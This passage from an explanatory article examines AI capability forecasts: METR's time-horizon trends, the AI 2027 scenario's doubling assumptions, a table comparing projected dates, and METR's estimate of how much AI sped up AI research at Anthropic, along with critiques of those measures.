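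The choice of scale matters much less for predicting when AIs will reach a given level. Straight lines fitted to the logarithms of horizons and to the index give similar dates as long as both trends stay straight, but the dates change a lot if the trend bends.

### From time horizons to automated research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, assumed that the length of software tasks AIs can complete would grow faster than exponentially. It put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months and supposed that each doubling would take 15% less time than the one before. By March 2027, AIs would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person years. They could then take over the programming at an AI company, which would speed up research and lead to much more capable systems within months.

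The usual argument for an upward bend is that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task that people can do, however long. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before AGI arrives. Kwa considers this a good argument, but it does not establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in February 2026. The first doubling takes four months, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

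| Each doubling takes | One working month | One working year | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% less time than the last | February 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| The same time | May 2027 | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | July 2027 | June 2029 | January 2032 |

In the first row, the intervals add up to 27 months and the horizon becomes infinite in April 2028, like the population in the doomsday equation. The three assumptions give dates only five months apart for a horizon of one month of work, but four years apart for ten years of work. It is hardly possible to distinguish them using data up to 2026. Jonas Moss made much the same point in the title of his February 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

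The AI Futures Project, where several of the scenario's writers work, has since built a more detailed model. It estimates what horizon an AI would need to take over all of a company's coding, how the difficulty of each doubling changes, and how much AI speeds up research. According to Kwa, changing only the assumption about the difficulty of successive doublings can move the date of the first such AI from 2028 to 2050. The measured trend therefore leaves most of the uncertainty about that date unresolved.

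When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. If that pace had applied from the start, the March 2027 milestone would move to about March 2028. The scenario was too fast, but closer than a reader might expect of such a dramatic forecast, and METR's original trend was too slow. In April 2026 the project estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, about the rate the scenario had started from.

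### Is AI speeding up its own development?

*AI 2027* also depends on AI accelerating AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from a METR team that examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, including results from unreleased AIs. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by October, Anthropic was improving its AIs on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. On Anthropic's index of test results, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

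METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. If so, without AI the rate would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and still directed the work themselves. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest system let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Its caution was reasonable, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

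Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to score, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The factor of 1.9 also depends on the index's scale, and would be too high if gaining a point near the top takes less real progress than gaining one lower down.

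Still, the result is higher than several informed people had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz considers a factor of two several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-driven improvement less than a year away. There is very little evidence for that extrapolation, because one estimate of a doubled pace does not show that the pace will double again. Another doubling depends on whether faster research more than offsets the growing difficulty of new discoveries. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that judgement.

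The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work tasks at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's graph suggests. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is strong evidence that test results overstate what AIs can do in practice, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress. The data cover only four months, and people may give AIs harder tasks as the AIs improve, which would hold down the success rate.

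METR's November update included the kind of work that automated research would require. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. Training AIs to choose a promising research question is much harder than training them to write code, because the answer may take months. An AI could reach a horizon of a working month on METR's software tasks and still need people to decide what it should work on.
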